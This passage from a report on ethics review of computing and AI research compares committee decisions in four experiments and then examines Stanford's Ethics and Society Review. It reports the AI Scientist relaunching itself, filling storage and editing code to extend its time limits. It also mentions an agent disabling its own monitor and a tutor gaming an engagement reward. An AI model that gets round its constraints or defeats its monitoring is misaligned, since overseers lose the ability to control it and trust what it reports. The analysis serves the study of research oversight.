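Researchers also have an interest in lighter review, and complaints that committees are slow and ignorant help them argue for it. An applicant can still reliably report that a committee took three months or had no computer scientist. But applicants are poor judges of whether a committee's questions were pointless, because a good question can look pointless to somebody who hasn't noticed the danger. Admissions deserve more weight than complaints, because a researcher has little to gain from describing a crashed router or colleagues who withheld information from a committee.

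Other evidence supports some of the complaints. Committee members in Scotland and Tanzania said they lacked technical knowledge, and the Canadian team that approached 69 universities recorded a delay of several months. No such evidence supports the claim that review makes no difference to safety. Testing it would require comparing similar projects with and without review, which none of these studies attempted.

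The interviews also cannot show how common any reported behavior is. One person's report of colleagues who withheld information shows that this happens, but it could happen in one application in five or one in five hundred.

### Machine learning researchers and the limits of the likeness

Hardly anyone seems to have asked machine learning researchers the same questions. In the closest recent study, *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people who build or study medical AI at five American academic institutions. They recruited participants through mailing lists, their own contacts and word of mouth. Seven of the 13 were graduate students or research assistants.

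The participants wanted IRBs to include somebody who understands AI, and several said that asking an IRB for guidance had left them confused. One said they had received so little training in AI ethics that "I don't even know what the problems are". Another focused on making models accurate rather than on ethics. The participants worried mainly about biased data and patients' privacy, which is natural in medicine, but these answers don't show how they would describe the risks of an agent that edits its own code. Fantus and colleagues present the study as a pilot and don't claim that its findings apply generally.

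Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers who knew far more about self-improvement, but asked them about the dangers of automated AI research and what governments should do. Existing surveys in AI are also a weak basis for tracking opinion over time. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of such surveys, found only one paper that reported several rounds of the same survey. A useful first step would be a short questionnaire for everyone who has published on self-improving agents, asking whether they approached a committee, what they told it and what it asked.

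Security researchers are the best guide for now, but they differ from the builders of agents in two ways. First, they have had longer to develop habits. The main internet measurement conference began asking authors to discuss ethics in 2009, and the four leading security conferences had all done the same by 2017. Second, they have an established routine for dangerous findings. They tell the maker of the faulty product and generally allow 45 to 90 days for a repair before they publish. Someone whose agent has learned to switch off its monitor has no obvious maker to tell, and other laboratories may be running similar code.

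Many machine learning researchers have little reason to think about review committees. *KNN Implementation Details Can Dramatically Change Performance* (2026), a technical machine learning paper, has "N/A" beside the checklist question about IRB approval because the work, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, had no human subjects. Security researchers are used to asking how somebody might defeat a safeguard. If agent builders are less used to it, they may leave details out of an application because they haven't noticed them.

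Scanners are also more predictable than self-improving agents. A scanner sends the traffic its author told it to send, and the author can slow it down or stop it when somebody complains. Accidents happen because the rest of the internet is unpredictable. A self-improving agent is itself unpredictable, and after a few rounds of changes it may no longer match the description in the application. To review an agent, even a committee that could fully understand a measurement plan would need to know which parts of the agent are guaranteed to stay the same.

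## Four computing experiments and what the committees decided

Researchers' complaints about a committee are hard to judge without knowing what the committee was told and what it decided. Enough of this is public to compare four well-known computing experiments. One measured internet censorship, one tested the defences of the Linux operating system, one placed AI-written comments on a web forum, and one sent AI-written papers to human reviewers. None involved a self-improving agent, though the last came fairly close.

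A committee can miss a danger because its members don't understand the technology or because its mandate doesn't cover that kind of danger. It can also see the danger and give good advice that the researchers ignore. These problems need different remedies, since adding an expert does little for a committee that has no power over the project.

### Encore

Encore (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) is a tool for finding out which websites governments block. Measuring censorship normally requires a computer inside the country, so Burnett and Feamster, of Georgia Tech and Princeton, used the browsers of ordinary web users. The owner of a website added a short piece of code to a page. When somebody opened the page, the code made their browser request something small, such as an icon, from another site that might be blocked, and report whether it loaded. Visitors generally did not know this was happening.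 Burnett and Feamster collected about 140,000 measurements this way, from some 88,000 internet addresses in 170 countries.

Such a request looks to anyone monitoring the network as if the visitor had tried to open the banned site. In some countries that could draw police attention to the visitor.

The researchers consulted the IRBs of both universities. Both boards declined to review the project formally, saying it collected no personally identifiable information and was not human-subjects research. This is a defensible reading of the Common Rule, since Encore set out to gather information about firewalls, not visitors. But it meant neither board had to consider what might happen to a visitor in Iran or China.

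The researchers made the most important safety change themselves. Out of ethical concern, they later cut their list of more than 300 web addresses to a few very popular sites, such as Facebook and YouTube. Browsers already contact those sites all the time because so many pages carry their buttons and videos.

SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, published the paper in 2015 with an unusual statement from its programme committee saying that it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. The committee said it would have rejected the paper unread if the researchers had not gone to their IRBs, or if an IRB had found the work unethical. The IRBs had raised no objection, so the committee accepted the paper. The conference was relying on the IRBs to have assessed the ethics of the project, but they had only decided that it was outside their remit.

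Burnett and Feamster argued that asking for consent could have made things worse, because a user who had agreed to take part could no longer truthfully deny knowing about the request. Nobody is known to have been harmed, but a user whom the police questioned about a banned site would have had no way to trace the request to Encore.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux runs most of the world's web servers. Volunteers and company employees send in changes to its code, called patches, and experienced developers called maintainers decide which to accept. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get a security hole past the maintainers.

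Wu and Lu looked for places in the code where a security hole was nearly complete and lacked only one condition. They then wrote three patches that supplied the missing condition, as Feitelson describes, and emailed them to the maintainers. Wu and Lu said that the faulty code never left those emails, and the maintainers rejected all three patches.

According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers had not realised that they were enrolling people in a study, and they contacted their IRB only when somebody advised them to during peer review of the finished paper. The board therefore judged the experiment after it had taken place.

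The committee decided that the study was not human-subjects research. Wu and Lu defended the decision by saying that they had written to the Linux "community" for feedback. Feitelson replies that a community consists of individuals, and that the researchers had dealt with some of them and learned how they behaved. Wu and Lu also wanted to keep the maintainers' names secret, because approving faulty code could embarrass them. A study without human subjects does not seem to need that precaution.

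Wu and Lu also wrote that they had received an "IRB-exempt letter". Under the Common Rule, an exempt study has human subjects but falls into a low-risk category, which is a different finding from having no human subjects. They may have used the term loosely, but it makes it harder to tell what the board had concluded.

Once the board had decided that the study was outside its remit, it had no duty to ask further questions, even obvious ones. It did not have to ask what would have happened if a maintainer had accepted a patch and the researchers' warning had arrived late or gone unread. Nor did it have to ask whether somebody in charge of Linux could have given permission in advance without alerting the maintainers who handled the patches.

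The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the paper, and the researchers later withdrew it. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, banned the university from contributing and reversed its earlier contributions until someone could check them, which took considerable work. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board classified the affair as a "breach-of-trust incident". Much of the burden fell on maintainers who had never seen the three patches and on people at the university who had contributed good code.

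### AI-written comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive AI can be. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025), and The Decoder counts 1,783 AI-written comments. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to a post by the forum's moderators quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

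They also had a second AI read users' past posts and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comments could be tailored to each user. The instructions to this AI appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In them, the researchers told the model that it need not worry about privacy and that the users had given informed consent, though nobody had asked the users for it.

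According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received this project in advance, in April 2024, as one of four studies, and it was the only one with AI bots.

The university described the committee's response in a statement to 404 Media. The committee had told the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and had given them three pieces of advice:

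- justify the chosen approach better
- inform the participants as much as possible
- comply fully with the platform's rules

The university described the committee's assessments as recommendations that are "not legally binding" and added that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out and publishing a project. The committee's standing orders, *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), are consistent with this. The committee can give a positive opinion, a negative one, or a positive one with conditions, but the orders give it no power to stop a study or to check whether researchers have met the conditions. In its statement, the university did not specify which opinion the Reddit study received.

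The researchers did not follow the advice about the rules. They later admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also told users nothing until the experiment was over, because disclosure would have made it "unfeasible".

The committee may never have seen the experiment that took place. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators alleged that the committee had authorised arguments based on general values and that the researchers then switched to personalised ones without approval. If so, the committee had not assessed the profiling of users. Under the standing orders, researchers *should* submit an amendment when a change raises a new ethical concern, but the committee depends on them to do so. The three published pieces of advice don't mention false identities or profiling, though they are summaries and may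 leave things out.

By the time the study began, the committee had even less control over it. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving in September 2024, and that no Zurich researchers or students were involved while it ran. It therefore held the researchers responsible for the project and its publication. Yet the moderators say the faculty's ethics commission responded to their complaint by telling them that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university has not explained how these two positions are consistent.

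The moderators also quoted a reply in which the university called the risks "minimal" and the insights important, and refused to suppress the results. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced formal legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before an experiment starts. Its reviews would still be advisory unless the faculty also changed its powers.

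### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a system that automates machine learning research. Given a broad topic, it proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and writes a paper. To find out whether these papers could pass peer review, its builders, at Sakana AI and several universities, submitted three to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers there assessed 43 papers, including these three. One of the three scored 6.33 out of 10, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers told the team that it would very probably have been accepted, although Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) concedes that they could in theory still have rejected it.

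Before the experiment, the team applied to the University of British Columbia's Behavioural Research Ethics Board, which the researchers also call an IRB. The board approved the project under the number H24-02652. According to Lu and colleagues, the approved protocol required that reviewers know a small number of the submissions were AI-generated, though not which ones, and that they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. The team also had to withdraw its papers afterwards, regardless of the reviews.

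The approval therefore covered an experiment on human reviewers. In their contributions list, Lu and colleagues credit one researcher with leading the approval process "for the workshop experiments". Committee review was sensible here, because reviewers volunteer their time and might resent unknowingly spending it on a machine's work. The conditions also seem to have worked. In a report on the system's second version, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write both that reviewers knew in advance and that they learned of the experiment only afterwards. These statements are compatible if the early notice was general and the details came later.

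In addition to reviewing how the team would treat people, the university reviewed and approved the researchers' outside ties, including jobs and consulting work at Sakana AI, under its conflict-of-interest policies.

The automated research itself also carried risks, which Lu and colleagues discuss in the paper's supplement. They report that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated it from the rest of the computer. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of running processes grew out of control. In another, it saved its work so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

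Lu and colleagues write that the system's ability to get round the experimenters' constraints has implications for AI safety. They strongly recommend running it in a closed container with restricted internet access and limits on storage and processes. In that discussion they mention no outside body that had reviewed these risks, and the protocol they describe covers only the reviewers and the papers, so probably nobody outside the team had examined the risks.

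*The AI Scientist* (2024), published the August before the workshop, had already described the weak sandboxing and made much the same recommendation. The supplement's account refers to human-written templates that only the first version of the system used, so the version that wrote the workshop papers may have run under better conditions. Either way, a committee looking into the danger could have read about it in a public document.

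No harm seems to have followed, and the paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. A program that keeps relaunching itself is mostly a nuisance on the team's own machine, but on a university's shared computers it could stop other people's work. The researchers also used committees as the rules required, though the result is rather odd. An experiment in which workshop reviewers read three extra papers needed approval, but the Darwin Gödel Machine, from some of the same researchers, did not.

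### Was missing knowledge the problem?

*Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice* (Macnish and van der Ham, 2020) offers one explanation for results like these. It argues, partly from Encore, that university committees are often poorly equipped to advise on computer security research because of who sits on them. Members need to understand a technical action to see whom it might hurt. Those who mostly know medicine or social science may not see that a plan to load icons from websites could affect people, and so raise no objection. The researchers then proceed, believing that the committee has checked the ethics.

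Sri Ramulu and colleagues, summarising earlier research, give two reasons why boards fail to help with security studies. The boards may lack subject knowledge, as Macnish and van der Ham argue, or they may decline a study because it has no human subjects. One way to separate these explanations is to ask what giving the committee a specialist, a wider mandate or more power would probably have changed in each case.

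| Experiment | With a specialist on the committee | With a mandate that covered risks to outsiders | With binding advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encore | Might have recognised the danger to web users | Would have had to weigh that danger | No change, since neither board set conditions |
| Linux patches | Might have recognised the maintainers as human subjects | Would have had to consider everyone who uses Linux, but too late | No change, since the board set no conditions |
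| Reddit comments | Probably little change | Little change, since forum users were already within the mandate | Might have changed or stopped the study |
| The AI Scientist | Little change, since the application was about reviewers | Would have had to look at the sandbox | No change, since the team kept to the agreed terms |

These are judgments about what might have happened, and someone else could fill in a few cells differently. But a wider mandate would have made a difference in more of the cases than a specialist would have.

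Encore is the best evidence for Macnish and van der Ham's argument. A network specialist could have explained to the IRBs what a censor would see. The specialist might also have questioned whether the project collected no identifiable information, since it recorded IP addresses, which can sometimes be traced to a person. But the networking experts on the SIGCOMM programme committee didn't reach a clear verdict either. They called the paper controversial, largely because their field had no accepted rules for such experiments. They understood the danger, which the IRBs may not have, but that wasn't enough for them to decide what to do about it.

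In the Linux case, knowing how patches are handled could have changed the board's ruling. A patch goes to particular people, who read it and reply, so a board member who had sent one would have found it hard to accept that the researchers had written only to a community. Still, no member could have prevented the experiment, because the board heard about it afterwards. A better committee cannot fix that by itself. Under the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty committee does not register studies that have already started collecting data. A similar rule at Minnesota would not have protected the maintainers, but it would have denied the researchers a letter to show to the conference.

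The Zurich case is the clearest evidence that lack of technical knowledge is not the main reason committees fail. The committee's standing orders allow it to consult an AI specialist, and it may or may not have done so. But its advice to inform people and obey the platform's rules was good, and required no knowledge of language models. If the researchers had followed it, they could not have run the experiment in that form, because the forum banned AI-generated comments. A specialist might have asked to see the instructions to the profiling AI and noticed the false claim about consent. That would have given the committee a stronger objection but no more power to enforce it.

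Macnish and van der Ham could reply that knowledge and mandate are connected, because a committee that doesn't understand a project may misjudge whether it involves human subjects. This is a good reply for Linux and perhaps for Encore. It works less well for the AI Scientist, because a runaway program would fall outside a mandate to protect research participants even if every committee member understood it.

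The knowledge can also come from outside the committee. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends independent ethics review but suggests that fellow researchers may be better than institutional committees at assessing technical aspects, such as whether a study's design is valid. Their review could prevent harm only if they saw the plan before the study began. The conference reviewers who questioned Encore and the Linux study saw them only after the experiments were over.

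A single project on a self-improving agent could raise all of these problems. A committee might decline to review the plan, as the two IRBs did with Encore. If it accepted the plan, the experiment could still depart from it, as the Reddit study allegedly did, but without any researcher deciding on the change. The researchers could also move to another institution and continue there, since the code is easy to copy. A specialist on the committee would help only if the committee received the plan before the experiment began, its mandate covered outsiders and somebody could enforce its conditions.

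### What four famous cases cannot show

People know about these experiments because they attracted attention, which makes them a poor sample of what committees do. Four serious failures would be alarming in 100 computing projects but a very good record in 10,000. These cases can't show how often committees fail, because nobody has counted how many such projects they have handled.

The selection is probably unfair to committees because a collection of scandals will contain few examples of expertise working, even if it works often. If a member with technical knowledge persuades a researcher to drop a dangerous plan, there is no paper, angry forum discussion or case study. This is a reason to be careful with the comparison above, which found that missing knowledge played only a modest role.

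But choosing famous experiments may also make the committees look better than they are. Linux maintainers and Reddit moderators noticed what had happened to them, or learned of it from the researchers, and knew how to complain in public. A person who got into trouble because of a request their browser had made would probably never find out why. Experiments that harm people who don't know the cause are much less likely to become famous, whatever the committee decided.

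The AI Scientist, unlike the other three, caused no scandal. It shows that an approval can fail to cover running an AI system, but nothing went wrong outside the laboratory that a wider review would have prevented. Encore, too, could have harmed users, but no injuries are known. Whether either case counts as a committee's failure depends on how much risk to outsiders one thinks is acceptable.

The committees' own reasoning is also largely missing. The accounts of Encore, Linux and the AI Scientist come mainly from the researchers, and the Zurich account comes from a university press office and the forum's moderators, all of whom had something to defend. Minutes of the meetings might show that a board discussed the danger at length and then decided that its rules left it no choice, or that it reviewed the form only briefly.

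Single cases are still good evidence of what can happen. Encore and the Linux study show that an experiment can be ruled "not human-subjects research" and still pose a real risk to people outside the study, so such a ruling should never count as evidence that an experiment is safe. The Zurich study shows that researchers can receive sound advice in advance and go ahead without following it.

To find out how often these things happen, someone would have to study ordinary applications instead of famous ones. A university could draw 200 computing projects at random from its committee's files, including those the committee returned as outside its remit. Security specialists who did not know the committee's decisions could then look for risks to outsiders in each plan, and the university could ask the researchers what happened afterwards. This would still miss projects whose researchers never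 applied.

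## Review bodies built for computing and AI research

Since 2020, Stanford University has run the Ethics and Society Review, which is meant for projects like Encore that can affect outsiders but have no human subjects in the legal sense. Researchers applying for certain grants must describe the risks their work poses to society, and they get no money until they have completed the process.

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the idea for the review began with an email about a rejected grant. In the email, Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein saw funding as a way to act on this, because AI researchers need it even if they may never need an IRB's approval.

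### From statement to funding

Researchers applying to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) attach a statement, usually about a page long, to their proposals. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe its two parts. Researchers first set out the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

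The instructions also include a question about what would happen if someone else built on the work or a company copied it. An American IRB should not consider such long-range effects, but for a self-improving agent with public code, this is one of the main questions.

HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal. One comes from the proposal's broad field, such as engineering or medicine, and another brings a different perspective. Each reader writes comments and gives a private score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers have to respond.

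Researchers who don't have to respond receive the panel's comments along with a recommendation for funding. Those who must respond explain what they will do about the panel's concerns, and the panelists read the reply. If doubts remain, one of the chairs continues the exchange by email or in a meeting. Panelists stay anonymous in the first round to avoid damaging relations with colleagues. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

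In one early case, six faculty members proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked what the system would learn if it were rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term. It might focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. It would then raise its score without doing its job, as Agent 114 did when it disabled its detector. The team answered that this problem was part of the research and promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout.

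Another exchange ended less convincingly. A team developing stress sensors for workplaces wrote that it would take privacy seriously but named no specific protections. After talking to a chair, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but not what should happen once companies sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk, though an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore the papers.

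### The first-year results

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and on ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

A perfect approval record could mean that the coaching worked or that the panel found it hard to refuse proposals. The record is also short, and a panel that refused one proposal in 20 on average would still approve 41 in a row about one time in eight.

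Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the 35 seed proposals by theme.

| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panelists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
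| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Errors by the tool or its users | 2 | 4 |
| Research methods and merit | 1 | 2 |

Panelists raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 proposals, but suggested ways to reduce a risk on only six. Some researchers noticed this. One in medicine said that the hard part was working out how much an ethical concern mattered, and that the panel had not helped with that.

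People from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those who were not required to respond to the panel would do so only if they had to. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. In the published charts, which show 26 answers to this question, four of the six people who had to respond to the panel reported an influence, as did 11 of the 20 who did not. The sample is tiny, but these results suggest that writing the statement may matter about as much as the exchange with the panel.

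It probably helps that somebody will read the statement. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

The interviews suggest that the review had a more modest influence. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed, including one whose team was thinking of reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six expected changes but said it was too early to name any. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about. Four in 16 is probably a better guide than 58% to what the review had changed by then.

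### Five years of proposals

In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and more than $67 million in funding. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Errors by the AI tool, including malfunctions, came up in 34%. The organisers said that when no feasible precaution is enough for the risk, they discuss it with the researchers and then inform the funder. They did not report how often this had happened.

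The letter's strongest example in favour of the scheme is a project to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. The examples in the scheme's instructions helped the researchers realise that someone could use their tool to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the organisers, who began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

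None of the scheme's published examples involves an agent that acts on computers by itself or changes its own code. The panel may have reviewed such a project, since most proposals are not public, but the letter does not list autonomy or self-modification among the common risks. The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects, so a Stanford team seeking one of these grants for a self-improving agent would have to go through it.

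### How good is the panel's judgment?

The panel has more technical knowledge than most review committees. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* lists seven faculty panelists for 2021–2022, including Emma Brunskill from computer science and Johan Ugander from management science and engineering. The others came from communication, sociology, philosophy, history and biomedical ethics. Bernstein was one of the four chairs, and earlier panelists included Dorsa Sadigh from computer science and James Zou from biomedical data science. The question about the AI tutors suggests that this knowledge was useful.

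But the panel is set up to look for dangers that arise when people use a technology. In their letter, the organisers recommend studying its use in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a school, instead of focusing on the technology itself. This is a good way to find bias in a diagnostic tool, but an agent that edits its own code could go wrong in the laboratory before anyone has a use for it. Bernstein and colleagues also regard comments on research methods as a sign that panelists are straying into the merit review, although the panel did debate when a flawed method becomes an ethical problem. A panelist who noticed that an agent could edit its own monitor might therefore be unsure whether to mention it.

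Reviewing projects before they are funded has a similar drawback. Researchers can still change the whole direction of a project at that stage, but they may not have decided which files the agent can edit or which addresses it can reach. A panel could have them promise a secure sandbox, but somebody would have to check it later.

Nobody seems to have given two Stanford panels the same proposal, so the consistency of their decisions is unknown. Judging from the pilot, Bernstein and colleagues think two panels would probably show a similar level of concern, but they give no figures and call for a proper study. The average kappa of 0.96 they report measures how well two people agreed when sorting the panels' comments into themes, not whether two panels would make the same comments.

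Checking whether panelists judge proposals consistently would take fairly little work. At least two panelists already score every proposal, so the organisers could publish how often those scores agree. They could also send ten of the next 40 proposals to a second pair of panelists who didn't know about the first pair.

The people who ran the review also evaluated it. As precautions, they used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, and the co-author who was a dean did not analyse the data. The evaluators also published plenty of criticism and acknowledged that they had not measured researchers' attitudes beforehand. But the researchers who answered had just been through a review tied to their funding, and some may have wanted another grant. A few had chosen this grant programme because it included the ethics review.

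Independent evaluators would help, but they would also need to measure whether the panel found the right risks. Willingness to return and influence on a project's design are worth knowing, but they do not show this. The 73% of respondents who thought the review had made public criticism less likely were judging the risk to their own reputations. As with ordinary committees, there is no evidence on whether the panel's judgments are valid.

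### Sharing experts between universities

Few universities could assemble a panel like Stanford's, and some have tried to use the staff and boards they already have. At a Texas A&M campus, the chief information security officer helped set up a separate panel for risky cybersecurity work. Basile (2021), in *The CIRP*, presents it as a way to turn a "no" into a "yes". The panel brings in people who could test a sandbox, though the slogan suggests that they see their job as finding a way to approve projects. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review* (2023) instead offers self-assessment questions and a model policy that existing boards could adopt.

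A more ambitious idea is to share experts through a federation of ethics boards, which Alexandra Dirksen of TU Braunschweig and colleagues proposed in *Don't Patch the Researcher, Patch the Game* (2024). According to TU Braunschweig's *Responsible research* (2025), researchers would send their plan to a central office while still designing the study. The office would assign it at random to a panel at one of the member institutions, taking into account technical specialism and reliability. The panel would help improve the plan and then issue a certificate, which the researchers could show to conferences and funders. A public database would record at least some of the decisions.

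The federation would help researchers whose university has no suitable board, a common problem in computing. It would also give specialists more practice. One university's committee might review a self-improving agent only once every three years, but a panel shared by 30 such universities would review about ten a year. Random assignment would also make it harder for researchers to pick a lenient board, at least on the first attempt.

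These advantages partly conflict. If only two panels in the federation understood agents, assigning plans at random would mean choosing between those two, and they might miss the same problems. The office would also need to know which panels were reliable, and nobody can yet measure that. TU Braunschweig describes the aim mainly as protecting human subjects and their data, so the federation would need a wider remit before it could review a program that threatens other people's computers.

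The federation is still a proposal. Nobody has shown that universities would accept one another's certificates, pay for the central office or free up their experts' time. If it starts, its organisers could test consistency from the beginning by sending a small share of plans to two panels, as NeurIPS did with papers.

### One body for a whole field

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a steering body for the whole field of computer security. The four leading security conferences each have their own ethics rules, which change often. Three have an ethics committee that can advise the programme chairs to reject a paper but cannot reject it itself. One interviewee had seen one of these conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

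The team interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers and asked them to rate possible reforms from 1 to 5, ignoring feasibility, so the scores are probably too favourable. A single ethics committee for all four conferences scored 4.00 on average, and adding outside ethics experts scored 4.60. The interviewees were less sure that a single committee could work, because the conferences have tight deadlines and separate managements, and somebody would have to fund the committee and answer for its decisions.

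Hantke and colleagues therefore recommend a looser arrangement in which the steering body would write shared policies and teaching materials and advise on difficult projects at the design stage, while each conference would still decide its own cases. They have started a public wiki as a first step. Shared rules would remove one source of inconsistency, but committees can still apply the same rule differently, as American IRBs do with the Common Rule.

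A more awkward problem with the plan for early advice is that the researchers who most need it may not ask for it. Many security researchers say they want such advice, as did three of the junior interviewees. But two senior interviewees recalled an earlier service that answered ethics questions about papers and closed partly because few people used it. They also suspected that the researchers who most needed it were not thinking about ethics beforehand. If they are right, mostly careful laboratories would use an advice service on self-improving agents. Stanford avoids this problem by making every applicant take part.

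### Advice or refusal

The Stanford organisers see themselves mainly as coaches. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, argue that researchers must be the main safeguard because only they are involved at every stage of the work. This is particularly true of a self-improving agent, which may change hundreds of times after a panel has read the plan. Waeiss and colleagues also worry that researchers who depend on a board for approval will leave the ethics to the board.

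Coaching may also make people more honest. Some security researchers tell their committees as little as possible to get an easy approval, whereas the team with the toxicity tool went back to the organisers with a problem it had failed to solve, which it might not have done if it had expected them to stop the project. A panel can also be wrong to refuse a project. One engineer told the Stanford interviewers that ethical concerns about the outcome of research can make it more important to study. For example, the run that produced Agent 114 showed how an agent can defeat its own monitoring, and a nervous panel might have blocked the run.

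One argument for letting review bodies refuse projects is that some researchers don't take advice. The Reddit researchers went ahead without following the Zurich committee's good advice. Coaching works best with researchers who already want to be careful, but a review body is needed most for those who don't. Researchers also get the publication if an experiment goes well, while outsiders bear much of the risk if it goes badly, so it seems wrong to leave the final decision to the researchers. And some plans may have no adequate safeguard, however willing the team is to improve them.

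In the Stanford survey, 20 of 26 researchers agreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and only one disagreed. Several interviewees wanted rejection to come only after a real attempt to fix the plan. One medical researcher wanted a panel with the power to reject proposals to also be accountable for those it approves. The researcher assumed that an IRB gets into trouble if it passes too many harmful studies, but that nothing similar would happen to the Stanford panel.

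In practice, the Stanford panel falls between advising and ruling, because its advice is hard to ignore when it can delay a grant. The European Research Council goes further by writing researchers' promises into the grant agreement for ethically complex projects, according to Waeiss and colleagues. This approach would suit research on a self-improving agent quite well. A panel could advise on most of the plan and insist on a few checkable conditions, such as keeping the monitoring code out of the agent's reach and naming the events that will end the run. It would refuse approval only if the researchers rejected those conditions.

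Someone would still have to check at the right time. In 2021, Stanford was arranging for researchers to report changes in their annual grant reports, but a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. Researchers could also avoid the conditions by finding other funding. Bernstein and colleagues mention this option to reassure people who worry about academic freedom, but it also means that if the panel refused a plan, the team could take it to another funder.

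## Evidence on box-ticking

The Stanford panel works from a statement of about a page. A carefully thought-out statement can look much the same as a paragraph copied from an old application, and a committee that only ticks boxes will not try to tell them apart.

### How review becomes form-filling

A committee with a long agenda tends to spend its time on what it can settle, such as the wording of a consent form. It can spot a missing signature in seconds and without dispute, but recognising a dangerous experiment can take days, and experts may still disagree about it afterwards. Committees can miss problems even in consent forms, as IRBs did when they approved incomplete ones for the ventilator trial.

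The sociologist Sarah Babb gives a historical explanation in *Regulating Human Research* (2020). American IRBs began as committees of professors who reviewed their colleagues' work in their spare time. Around 2000, federal regulators suspended research at several leading institutions. Other universities feared they would be next, so they hired full-time administrators who knew the regulations. These administrators took over much of the work, and the IRB Babb describes is now closer to a compliance office than a panel of peers.

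Such an office has good reason to care about paperwork, because missing paperwork is more likely to cause trouble than a missed risk, even when the missed risk would matter more. An inspector who opens a file years later can see at once that the minutes record no vote. But the inspector would have to understand the study to see that the committee missed a risk, and would probably look only if somebody had been hurt.

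Michael Power, who studies accounting, described the general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors usually can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, and organisations learn to build systems that are easy to inspect. One office may then keep the records while everyone else works as before. In a laboratory, this could take the form of an ethics section that a student writes the night before the deadline. People may also change how they do the work so that it will look good in an audit. For example, a team might log every change its agent makes, because logging is easy to describe, but never test whether the agent could alter the log.

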